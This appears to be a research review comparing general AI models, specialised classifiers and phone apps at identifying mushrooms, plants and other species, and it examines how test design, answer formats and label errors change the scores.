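He and colleagues tested three explanations for the model's improvement after training. The first was that it extracted better visual features, but a linear probe on 200 bird species scored 84.3% before training and 85.0% after. The second was that it knew more about the species. In that case, its internal representations should place birds of the same genus closer together than birds of different genera, but training changed this very little. The third was that it made better use of what it knew. They showed the model photographs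 with a right or a wrong species name and recorded its internal state after the question. The states for right and wrong names formed more distinct groups in the trained model than in the original. He and colleagues concluded that training had improved the model's use of its knowledge far more than its visual features or the knowledge itself.

The probe provides the strongest evidence. Before any training, the model's features were enough for a simple classifier to name 84% of the birds, while the model itself picked the right bird from listed options only 59% to 65% of the time. The other two tests provide weaker evidence, because similarity between related birds is a narrow measure of knowledge and the evidence for the third explanation is a two-dimensional plot. The method also had limits. When He and colleagues scored free answers from 0 to 100 by how close they came in meaning to the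 right name, the score rose only from 34 to 40 on flowers outside the training, and fell from 53 to 46 on aircraft. The model may not have known those names, and the method cannot help a model make better use of names it doesn't know.

Yu and colleagues tested the connection in the other direction, from name to picture, using models that can also generate images. They gave one such model, Bagel, the name of a bird species and asked for an image. A probe using Bagel's features could name the species in 82% of real bird photographs, but in only 37% of Bagel's drawings. Part of that gap may come from Bagel's drawing ability rather than its knowledge of the species.

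Misleading text can also outweigh what a photograph shows. When Yu and colleagues added a sentence wrongly suggesting that the bird was a black-footed albatross, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. Heavily blurring the photographs lowered it only to 65.6%. A forager's mistaken guess, such as "I think I've found a chanterelle", may therefore do more harm than a blurry photograph.

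### What the photograph leaves out

Some photographs don't show enough for anyone to identify the species. The information ceiling of a set of photographs is the highest accuracy that any system could reach from what they show. Researchers can estimate it directly by asking several experts to name the species in the photographs, then checking their answers against labels that don't depend on the photographs, such as DNA results. A specialised tool gives a rougher estimate, because any photograph from which it names the species correctly, other than by luck, must contain enough information to do so.

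Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues compared BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP-2, with general models. They gave every model a list of the 96 animal species and tested it on clear photographs from iNaturalist and on pictures from camera traps, automatic cameras in the wild whose pictures are often dark, blurred or missing part of the animal. BioCLIP fell from 89.0% on the clear photographs to 71.0% on the camera traps, and the best general model, Qwen3-VL 8B, fell from 56.5% to 34.2%. The samples are too small to distinguish between these losses of 18 and 22 points. All the models also lost accuracy at the level of genus and family, so the problem was not confined to fine distinctions. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues conclude that poor pictures reduce any system's accuracy, and that general models are not especially vulnerable to them.

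The two are less alike in proportion, since BioCLIP lost a fifth of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL 8B lost two-fifths. Picture quality also does not explain most of the general model's errors. On camera-trap pictures cropped to the animal, BioCLIP got 71% right and the best general model 32%. So at least 39 in every 100 pictures showed enough to identify the animal, but the general model got them wrong. Some of that difference is probably because the researchers compressed the general models but not BioCLIP.

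No comparison with experts exists for Quesma's photograph of the death cap from above. If an expert could not identify the mushroom from that photograph either, "brittlegill" was a reasonable guess, and the model's mistake was to name any mushroom without asking to see the stem.

### Does more reasoning help?

If a general model often has the knowledge but fails to use it, more time to think before answering should help. The mushroom ranking doesn't settle whether it does. Quesma notes that GPT-6 Astra is outstanding at mathematics and puzzles, yet it came 11 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Migdał suggests that knowledge may matter more than intelligence for tasks like this. But the two models differ in their encoders and training data as well as their reasoning, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. The ranking does show that strong reasoning is not enough to win.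 Testing whether reasoning helps requires keeping the model and the photographs the same and changing only the amount of thinking.

When He and colleagues added "let's think step by step" to their untrained model's prompt, its accuracy went from 74.68% to 74.79%. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning scored almost the same whether it reasoned first or gave only the answer. The most accurate method in that paper also produced the shortest reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a model that misdescribes one part of the picture tends to build on the mistake instead of rechecking the image.

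A model can also fit its explanation to a name it has already given. When shown the deadly brown roll-rim mushroom, Gemini 3.8 Flash first called it a shiitake, then cited its cap, gills, margin and stem as evidence for shiitake. It attributed the cracks in the cap to cold or dry weather.

Most experiments that vary frontier models' reasoning effort test other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested the models on 85 questions that need careful looking. GPT-5.5 answered two correctly (2.4%) with no reasoning and nine (10.6%) at the highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 did not improve with 31 times the spending. More effort also made no real difference to GPT-6.2 Sol on Roboflow's easy questions.

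Reasoning does help with some images. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, every model did better with thinking on, though GPT-5 did little better at high effort than at low. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared nine models with and without thinking on spatial questions about video. Thinking raised scores by 3.9 points on average when the answer required combining several frames, and lowered them by 1 point when the current view was enough.

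To name a mushroom, a model must both take in one view correctly and weigh several candidates against one another. Fine-R1 learned the second step from worked examples, and reasoning helped only after this training in how to compare. A tester could easily check whether the longer thinking built into frontier models also helps with mushrooms by repeating Quesma's test at a low and a high thinking setting. Quesma has published its code and its list of photographs, and a run of all 1,040 through GPT-6 Astra cost $18.94.

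## How accurate are specialised tools?

Specialised tools usually beat general models at naming species, but they are often wrong too. BioCLIP, the specialised tool in the animal test by Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, got 11% of the clear photographs wrong with only 96 names to choose from. Phone apps usually have more names to choose from, and their users take worse pictures.

### Mushroom apps

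Researchers tested 12 mushroom identification tools on more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species in a study published in *npj Science of Food*. According to a news report, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool was right about 86% of the time and the worst less than 10% of the time. The news report doesn't name the tools, so some may have been chatbots rather than specialised tools.

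Because accuracy varies so much between tools, the claim that a general model is "better than a mushroom app" means little unless we know which app. A model that got 65% of those photographs right would have scored more than 55 points above the worst tool and about 20 points below the best.

The tools did badly when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, or the mushroom had been cleaned for cooking or was still an immature button. Cleaning is a particular problem with death caps, because a forager who trims the stem may throw away the sac that would have identified the mushroom.

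*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, an older Australian study, found much lower accuracy. Three researchers each ran three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that had gone to Victoria's poisons centre and botanic gardens in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed what the specimens were. Picture Mushroom named 49% of them correctly, and Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each named 35%. The margins of error are very wide, so the order of the apps could easily be due to chance. The sample also probably contained more poisonous species than a walker would normally photograph, because people contact a poisons centre when they fear that someone has eaten something dangerous. The researchers did the study because they had seen more poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible.

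Some mushroom apps can't name most species because they choose from a short, fixed list. According to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, in October 2021 Mushrooms App recognised 210 species, Mushroomizer 530 and Mushroom Identificator 900. The main *FungiTastic* test covers 2,336 species, so an app that recognises 210 could name at most 9% of them. Such an app might still satisfy most users, who mainly photograph common mushrooms. All three apps had user ratings of at least 4.2 out of 5.

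A 2026 medical review, *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, describes mushroom identification apps as too inaccurate for safe use and warns that false reassurance from them can delay a call for help. It cites ANSES, France's food safety agency, which advises against eating mushrooms identified only by an app.

Informal reviews are weaker evidence. *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps* (Common, 2026) tested six apps on only ten familiar British fungi in November, so each mistake lowers an app's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Common also suspects that an earlier comparison of plant apps on the same blog overrated them because most of the plants were easy.

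### Plant apps in the field

The evidence on plant apps is better. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) tested two apps on 5,291 photographs of 119 species from Alberta, Canada. Two botanists identified the plants in 54 small grassland and forest plots and marked individual ones, which a second team photographed. The photographs therefore included young and damaged plants, and many not in flower, whereas many earlier studies had chosen good specimens.

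In 2024 the researchers ran the photographs through iNaturalist and Flora Incognita, a plant app that began with the flora of central Europe. They counted only each app's top suggestion.

| Photographs | Flora Incognita | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| All, right species | 79.2% | 66.5% |
| All, right genus | 88.4% | 73.7% |
| Herbs, right species | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| Trees, right species | 84.7% | 78.6% |
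| Shrubs, right species | 83.7% | 70.9% |
| Grasses and grass-like plants, right species | 53.3% | 31.9% |

Flora Incognita scored highest in every row, but its overall score excludes 209 photographs. The researchers left these out because the app's best guess scored below 0.2 out of 1, and the app normally gives no answer below that threshold. They left out none for iNaturalist, whose software applies any such threshold before it returns a result. Counting the 209 as misses lowers Flora Incognita's overall score to about 76%, which is still well ahead.

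Wanigasinghe and colleagues could not say why iNaturalist did worse. Its model chose among about 90,000 kinds of organism, while Flora Incognita's covered about 16,000 kinds of plant. iNaturalist also trains on names its users agree on, while Flora Incognita trains only on photographs identified by experts. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

At least for grasses, accuracy depended even more on what the photograph showed than on the choice of app. Dry weather had limited flowering, and 74% of the pictures of grasses and grass-like plants showed only leaves and stems. When flowers or seed heads were visible, Flora Incognita's accuracy on these plants was 32.5 percentage points higher, and iNaturalist's was 50.1 points higher.

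Averaging each species' scores over two to eight pictures of the same plant also raised accuracy, to 72.5% for iNaturalist and 80.9% for Flora Incognita. This can correct for a misleading picture. For example, if one picture gives the wrong species 0.9 and the right one 0.1, but two others each give the right species 0.7 and the wrong one 0.2, the right species averages 0.50 and the wrong one 0.43. Flora Incognita already combines pictures this way when a user submits several, but iNaturalist analyses each one separately.

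### How much better are experts?

Neither Alberta result reached the 90% to 95% accuracy that Wanigasinghe and colleagues give for expert botanists. That range comes from a review of 59 studies of errors in vegetation surveys, in which botanists misidentified 5% to 10% of plants. Those botanists worked in the field, where they could turn a leaf over, feel it or smell it. The Alberta experts could do the same and still refined about 11% of their field identifications in the laboratory. The comparison therefore shows how far the apps are from replacing a botanist on site, but not how well a botanist would do with the same photographs.

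A 2018 contest gave experts and machines the same pictures of plants. According to *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025), the best automated system got 84% right, and even some highly skilled specialists found the task difficult. The organisers concluded that photographs often do not contain enough information to identify the species with certainty. If that is also true of field photographs like those from Alberta, even a perfect app would still fall short of the 90% to 95% range.

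### Why rankings of plant apps disagree

Wanigasinghe and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of plant apps published between 2019 and 2025 and found accuracies from 44% to 98.8%, with an average of 73.5%. Results for the same app also vary widely between studies. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (Campbell, Peacock and Bacon, 2023) tested six apps on 38 Irish species. Pl@ntNet, a citizen-science plant app, got 88% of flower photographs right, and Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, got 68%. The paper cites a study by Bilyk and colleagues in which the ranking was reversed, with Google Lens getting 92.6% of plants right and Pl@ntNet 55%.

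The scoring rule can change a ranking even when the photographs are the same. Campbell and colleagues scored every photograph in two ways. The strict rule gave an app a point only if its first suggestion was the right species. iNaturalist came last on flowers under this rule, with 3.6%, mostly because it often suggested a genus first. The second rule gave up to 3 points for how specific the right answer was and up to 5 for how high it appeared in the app's list. A correct genus in first place earned 7 of the 8 points. iNaturalist averaged 6.45 on this scale and rose to fourth, ahead of two apps that had easily beaten it under the strict rule. Its 3.6% reflects its caution about naming species and is a poor measure of whether it recognised the flowers.

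An app can give different answers for the same picture. *What plant is that?*, a 2020 test of apps on British plants, gave each app five images of a single sample photograph, and the five answers were sometimes very different. Every app's answers varied to some degree, and Candide's varied most. Moiré patterns, the false ripples that appear when a camera photographs a fine grid, may explain some of this variation. *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* (2026) had a sample of 61, which was too small to establish whether iNaturalist or Pl@ntNet was more accurate.

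Developers' own tests tend to be much larger, but the photographs can favour the developer's tool. According to *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (2026), the main model's first guess is right for 88.6% of test photographs. These are a random sample of the 18 million labelled pictures that Pl@ntNet uses to train and test its models, so they resemble the training pictures in subject, style and quality in a way that a stranger's phone pictures may not. Pl@ntNet did relatively poorly on a public collection of iNaturalist photographs. Its developers attribute this to the size of the pictures, which averaged 500 by 350 pixels, below the recommended minimum of 800 by 800.

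### Classifiers trained on Danish fungi

*FungiTastic*, the source of Quesma's mushroom photographs, avoids some of these problems by splitting its records by date. Picek and colleagues trained their classifiers on 433,701 photographs taken up to the end of 2021, used the 2022 records to check them during development and tested them on 91,832 photographs from 2023. A random split could put one picture of a mushroom in the training set and another picture of the same mushroom in the test set, which the split by year prevents. The classifiers also have to cope with changes in what people find, since wet and dry years bring up different fungi.

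The records come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science project. Experts can misidentify species that look alike, so the separate test set with DNA-based labels is a useful check on their identifications. That test set covers 725 species, about a quarter of the 2,829 in the training set.

The best classifier, a vision transformer called BEiT, identified the right species on its first guess in 75.3% of the 2023 photographs and within its first three guesses in 86.7%. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, got 66.9% right on its first guess. These classifiers received photographs shrunk to 384 by 384 pixels. When Picek and colleagues shrank the photographs further, to 224 by 224, BEiT's accuracy fell to 70.2%.

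BEiT does much worse by a measure that counts every species equally. For each species, let *P* be the share of the classifier's uses of that name that are correct, and let *R* be the share of the species' photographs that it names correctly. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a test includes ten photographs of one webcap species. The classifier recognises eight of them but also mislabels eight photographs of other species as that webcap. Its recall *R* is then 0.8, its precision *P* is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Averaging F1 over all species gives the macro-F1 score, in which a species with one test photograph counts as much as a species with a thousand. BEiT's macro-F1 is 44.5%, about 31 points below its top-1 accuracy, because it is good at identifying the fungi that Danes photograph often but poor at many of the others.

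Restricting the test to a few genera hardly changed the result. Picek and colleagues made a smaller set of 215 species from six genera of typical toadstools, including *Amanita*, the death cap's genus. BEiT, trained and tested on this set, got 74.8% right. It had far fewer species to choose from, but many of them were close look-alikes. The number of species on a closed list is therefore a poor guide to how hard a test is.

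### Why 75% and 65% are not comparable

BEiT's 75.3% can't be compared directly with the 65% that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored in Quesma's test, even though both sets of photographs come from *FungiTastic*. Common fungi dominate BEiT's test of more than 2,300 species, while Quesma's test gives 55 species roughly equal weight.

The same classifier can get quite different scores depending on what share of the test photographs show common species. Suppose it identifies 90% of photographs correctly for common species and 30% for rare ones. It would score 75% on a test where three-quarters of the photographs show common species. On a test with equal numbers of photographs of 55 species, it would score about 85% if 50 of the species were common, but only 74% if 40 were.

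Many of Quesma's species are well known, which would probably raise BEiT's score, but a few are rare. The published averages are not enough to work out the net effect.

BEiT's task was also easier because it had trained on photographs from the same project and chose from 2,829 names, all of species on record in Denmark. Gemini could answer with any fungus in the world. Quesma told the models that the photographs were Danish, but this gave them much less information than a list of Danish species would have.

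Anyone could test the two on the same photographs, since Picek and colleagues have published their trained classifiers and Quesma has published its list of photographs. The tester should leave out the few photographs from 2022, because Picek and colleagues used that year's records while developing the classifiers. The test would show how well BEiT identifies foragers' species, though BEiT would still have the advantage of its training and its shorter list.

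### Classifiers and general models on the same rare fungi

One contest, FungiCLEF 2025, has produced scores for specialised tools and general models on the same photographs. It used the rarest species in *FungiTastic*, which have only one to four labelled records to learn from. Entrants had to identify fungi from 2,427 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the first five guesses. Tam, Gustineli and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification*, entered a trained classifier and also tried four general models. The table combines their results with the contest's ranking, LifeCLEF's *FungiCLEF 2025 Benchmark*.

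| System | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winning entry | 78.9% |
| Tam and colleagues' best classifier | 47.3% |
| Organisers' stronger baseline | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 3.1% |

The specialised systems differ by more than 50 points, and much of that gap comes from how they deal with having so few examples. The winner used prototypes, which need little training. An encoder already trained on other pictures turns each labelled photograph into a vector, and the average of a species' vectors becomes its prototype. The system then gives a new photograph the name of the nearest prototype. The organisers' baseline did this with a single encoder, BioCLIP, while the winner combined several. Tam and colleagues instead trained a classifier on top of an encoder trained on 1.4 million plant photographs. That encoder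 did as well as one trained on fungi.

All four general models did worse than even the baselines, although Tam and colleagues gave them a lot of help. Each model received all the photographs of a specimen, from one to a dozen, along with the location, the season and the material the specimen was growing on. It also received lists of names to choose from. Because there were 2,427 names, Tam and colleagues asked in three rounds. The model ranked the most likely families, then genera within those families, then species within those genera.

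That procedure may have lowered the models' scores, because if the right family is missing from the first round's choices, the right species never appears in the last. A model that kept the right group 80% of the time in each of the first two rounds would have the right species on its final list only 64% of the time. Tam and colleagues did not report how many correct answers the models lost this way, but only a very large loss would explain the 65-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the winner.

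The bigger limitation is the choice of models. Tam and colleagues picked cheap ones, and the experiment cost about $30. They left out Gemini Pro because it cost about ten times as much as Flash, and Claude because they needed answers in a fixed format. All four models date from the first half of 2025. The result is good evidence that inexpensive models of that time could not identify rare fungi, but weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

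In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the right name among its first five guesses for 85% of Quesma's photographs, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in FungiCLEF. Some of that difference must come from the species, because a rare fungus with four records in Denmark is much harder to identify than a parasol mushroom, and some probably comes from the newer model being better. Running Gemini 3.8 Flash on the FungiCLEF photographs, with the same three rounds of questions, would show how much the model contributes.

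## How do answer format and labels change the score?

The general models that did so badly in FungiCLEF picked names from lists in three rounds, while the models in Quesma's test wrote five names from memory. To measure the effect of such a difference, a tester has to keep the model and the photographs the same and change only the answer format. Kisel and colleagues did this in March 2026 with 31,250 ImageNet photographs, five general models (the best was OpenAI's GPT-4o) and several classifiers trained on ImageNet.

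Earlier studies contradicted one another, and they used different answer formats. In 2024, Yuhui Zhang and colleagues found that general models were far worse at naming pictures than CLIP, an older kind of model that matches pictures to text. They tested the models with open answers and with a closed list of 100 names. *Revisiting MLLMs*, from the same year, used multiple choice and concluded that the newest general models had caught up with CLIP-style models.

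### One model, several scores

For open answers, Kisel and colleagues asked for the most specific label that fitted the main object, such as "golden retriever puppy". They then matched each answer to the nearest of the 1,000 category names with a text encoder, a network that turns a piece of text into a vector. If *e*(*a*) is the vector for the answer and *e*(*c<sub>k</sub>*) is the vector for the name of category *k*, the answer counts as the category with the highest similarity:

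$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{e(a)\cdot e(c_k)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(c_k)\rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and it falls as the texts have less in common. The answer "golden retriever puppy" should be closest to the label "golden retriever", so it should count as correct for a photograph with that label.

The closed-list prompt contained all 1,000 names, and an answer had to match one of them exactly, apart from capital letters. Earlier researchers had avoided such long lists because older models could not handle them. The tested models often gave a name that was not on the list, which is wrong under strict marking. Kisel and colleagues therefore also scored the closed list after using the text encoder to replace each off-list answer with the nearest listed name. The table shows the results against ImageNet's original labels.

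| | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, off-list answers wrong | 43.4% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 75.4% |
| Closed list, off-list answers mapped | 52.7% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Open answer, mapped | 62.0% | 59.2% | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Share of closed-list answers off the list | 26.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gains almost 19 points between the top row and the third. The strict rule marked all 8,364 of its off-list answers wrong, though 36% of them were fragments of a listed name. Mapping these answers to listed names recovered 9 points, and dropping the list added another 9. Its 43.4% score therefore depends on how well it sticks to a long list as well as how well it recognises things.

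The tester's choice of format also affects which model scores higher. InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points on the strict closed list but loses to it by 3 points on open answers. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better with the list, while the other two models did better without it.

### Turning an answer into a listed name

The score for an open answer also depends on the text encoder. Qwen3-VL's answers scored 57.7% with Sentence-BERT, an older encoder. The same answers scored 68.7% with a newer encoder, after the researchers placed each name in several standard sentences and averaged the vectors. Kisel and colleagues chose the best encoder for each general model by comparing scores on the test photographs, which slightly inflates the general models' scores.

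A cruder method counts an answer as right only if it contains the category's exact name, so a correct answer with a different spelling is marked wrong. He and colleagues also scored seven general models this way, and the models' averages ranged from 8% to 14%. Kisel and colleagues blame such text matching for the earlier finding that models always do worse with open answers than with closed lists.

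Mapping can also score wrong answers as right. Suppose a mushroom test's list includes the fatal dapperling but not the stinking dapperling. If a model answers "stinking dapperling" for a photo of a fatal dapperling, the nearest listed name may well be "fatal dapperling", and the answer would then score as right. The risk is small when the list covers everything a model is likely to say, but it grows when the list is short and full of similar names.

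In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) had the model match its own answer to a listed name. The model first answers an ordinary question about the picture in its own words. It then sees only that answer, not the picture, and picks the listed name that fits best. Constrained decoding keeps this choice on the list by blocking any token that would not continue a listed name.

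One study tested three open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on seven collections of birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food, with 100 to 1,486 names each. In the baseline, the models had to write a listed name as soon as they saw the picture. Letting them answer freely first raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 37.0% to 45.5% for Llama 3.2 and from 17.1% to 24.0% for InternVL3. Each figure is an average over 15 wordings of the same question, so a lucky prompt is unlikely to explain the gains.

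The results for Qwen2.5-VL on 200 bird species show how much the instructions matter:

| Instruction after the question | Must write a listed name at once | Answers freely, then picks a name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 59.9% |
| Answer with the species only | 40.1% | 47.7% |
| Answer from this list of 200 names | 38.7% | 41.1% |

The 0.9% is almost certainly an artefact of the software forcing the model to begin its answer with a bird's name. Asked an ordinary question, a model tends to begin with something like "The bird in this image". More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that adding the list to the question lowered accuracy by 19 points, although the list contains the right answer. Even asking for only the species lowered it by 12 points.

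These were small models, and Kisel and colleagues found the opposite with the much stronger GPT-4o, which did better when given 1,000 names. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rigid format can understate what a small model can identify, but weak evidence about frontier models. It also shows that mapping free answers to listed names needs care. In a sample checked by people, 35% of the free answers named something that was not on the test's list. About 71% of those still contained a real species, such as "Northern Mockingbird" where the list had only "Mockingbird". Even when an answer clearly contained a listed name, Llama 3.2 extracted it only 79% of the time, against 98% for Qwen2.5-VL.

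Frontier models can also lose points when they answer freely. Quesma showed nine chat models 360 photographs of poisonous species and asked, "What mushroom is that?" Most models named the right species about as often as when they had to list five names, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 36% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 25% to 17%. Quesma also reports a fall from 54% to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. That comparison is less secure because 54% is also Astra's score on all 1,040 photographs, including edible species, so the two figures may not cover the same photographs. A model answering freely may name only a genus or ask for another photograph, and both count as misses when the marker is looking for a species.

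A genus is still a partly right answer, and a tester can give it partial credit by placing answers on the tree of life. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, propose this for cases such as a model that says "conifer" when the label is Norway spruce. They score how correct an answer is separately from how specific it is. Rayeed and colleagues use a single number in Bio-VQA, called Wu–Palmer similarity:

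$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the deepest group containing both}}{\text{depth of the answer} + \text{depth of the right name}}$$

Counting the kingdom as depth 1, a genus has depth 6 and a species depth 7. If the photograph shows a death cap, the answer "*Amanita*" scores 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) = 0.92. The answer "false death cap", a species in the same genus, scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 0.86. "Field mushroom", which shares only the order, scores 2 × 4 / (7 + 7) = 0.57. A correct genus therefore scores higher than a wrong species, but the score reflects only how closely the two are related, not whether the named species is edible.

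### Where the wrong names come from

Multiple choice avoids the mapping problem because the model only has to return a letter, but the difficulty then depends on the wrong options (distractors). Kisel and colleagues took 625 photographs, each from a different category, and offered the original label with three distractors chosen in different ways. They compared this with the closed list, which amounts to 999 distractors.

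| Distractors | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Three with similar names | 95.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| Three that a trained classifier confuses with the right one | 90.7% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 79.9% |
| All 999 other names | 74.7% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 42.6% |

All four models appear equally good and almost perfect with random distractors, but their scores differ by up to 32 points with the full list. Kisel and colleagues report that confusable distractors lower scores by 10% to 15%. In this table, the drop ranges from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision.

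Distractors chosen for their similar names vary in difficulty. For "computer keyboard", the nearest names include "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which are hard to rule out. For "lens cap", they are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out. *Revisiting MLLMs* chose its harder distractors this way and reported a drop of only 2.3 points for an earlier Qwen model. Kisel and colleagues found drops of 4 to 11 points with a similar method. They took their hardest distractors from the mistakes of EVA-02, the best of their trained classifiers. That works for comparing general models with one another, but a test that included EVA-02 would be unfair to it, because every question would target its weaknesses. Someone testing mushroom identification could avoid this by taking look-alikes from a field guide or by pooling the mistakes of all the systems in the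 test.

Random distractors can even make a wrong label look right. People who later checked the 625 photographs found that the original label was not valid for 88. GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time, so it must have done so for nearly all of the 88. That label was presumably related to something in the picture, while the three random names were not. A model can score well on such a test by ruling out absurd options.

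Bio-VQA's distractors are somewhere in between. Rayeed and colleagues drew them at random from the same biological class as the right answer, so the wrong options for a bird are any three other birds. This helps to explain why their models scored 64.5% on common names with four options and 3.9% without options. Blind guessing explains only part of the gap. If a model knows a share *k* of the names and guesses among four for the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 64.5% implies a *k* of about 53%, still far above 3.9%. But a model that cannot name a wren may still know that it isn't an ostrich, a penguin or a flamingo, and the formula counts this partial knowledge as knowing the name.

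### Ten photographs at a time

Testers often send several photographs in one request to save money. Kisel and colleagues tested whether this affects the score. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored about the same with one, five or ten photographs per request. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 42.6% with one to 34.9% with five and 27.2% with ten, and it did particularly badly on photographs late in the batch.

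The stronger models scored higher when all ten photographs in a request came from the same category, because they tended to give every picture in a batch the same label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. A tester who sorts photographs into folders by species and sends them one folder at a time would inflate these scores without noticing. A classifier that processes each picture separately would not benefit, so the error would favour the general model.

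Asking for a category's number instead of its name also lowered scores. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% with names and 7.7% with numbers, and GPT-4o scored 74.2% and 70.2%.

### Photographs with the wrong label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, often taken from the search query that retrieved it, regardless of what else the picture shows. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a phone, a desk and a sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet categories. Under the original label, a model that answers "computer keyboard" is marked wrong, even though the keyboard is plainly visible.

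Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators relabel the photographs of 625 categories with every category that applied. They found one valid label for 57.8% of the photographs, several for 37.9% and none for 4.3%. An answer now counted as right if it matched any valid label. The models' answers stayed the same, but their scores changed:

| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% |
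| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| EVA-02 (trained classifier) | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 | 13.7 points | 7.7 points |

Almost half of GPT-4o's deficit disappeared. EVA-02 gained nothing, most likely because it had trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures labelled in the same way. If the labellers tended to call a certain kind of desk photograph "computer mouse", EVA-02 could learn to do so too. On the 1,894 photographs that have a single valid label different from the original, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%, which supports this explanation. Where the old and new labels agreed, EVA-02 was still about 10 points ahead.

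The exact size of the change is uncertain because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as right for the 1,345 photographs with no valid label, which raised every model's score. Without those photographs, the new scores are about 81.6% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for EVA-02, a gap of 8.0 points.

A more serious problem is that a model suggested 20 likely categories to the annotators for each photograph, so that they would not have to remember all 1,000. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, and general models may make similar ones. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL, for example, use image encoders trained to match pictures with text, much like the CLIP-style model that made the suggestions. The new labels may therefore be biased towards the answers such models give. Having a second group label a sample of the photographs without suggestions would show how large this effect is.

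Careful relabelling also left many errors. Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine the photographs on which the new and old labels disagreed, this time with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous options. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the new label, the annotators adopted its answer about half of the time, alone or alongside their own. GPT-4o may have spotted real mistakes, but these annotators too were choosing among suggestions.

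GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the newest proprietary model in the study. The researchers wanted to use GPT-5 but had trouble with its API.

In August, the same group addressed some of these problems in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, and left out photographs with no valid label when they tested GPT-5.4. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6% while EVA-02's stayed at about 91%, so the gap shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7.

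The labels therefore mattered almost as much as before, but a much larger gap remained. The full set includes the wild animals that the March study had mostly left out, which are hard to tell apart. GPT-5.4 also answered without a list, which had lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points in March. If GPT-5.4 loses as much, giving it a list would still leave a gap of about 8 points.

Volkov and colleagues also rescored both models with labels from earlier relabelling projects. EVA-02 led GPT-5.4 by 10.9 points with the labels that Tsipras and colleagues made in 2020 for 10,000 photographs, and by 18.1 points with those that Shankar and colleagues made the same year for 20,000. The difference comes from the labels rather than the photographs, because with Volkov and colleagues' own labels the lead was about 13.7 points on both sets of photographs.

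### Labels for look-alike species

The seven people who relabelled ImageNet were weakest on wildlife photographs, which matter most for species identification. They had no expert training in wildlife, relied on sources such as iNaturalist, and sometimes had to investigate further. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the North American sidewinder to non-experts. The annotators corrected the label after a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

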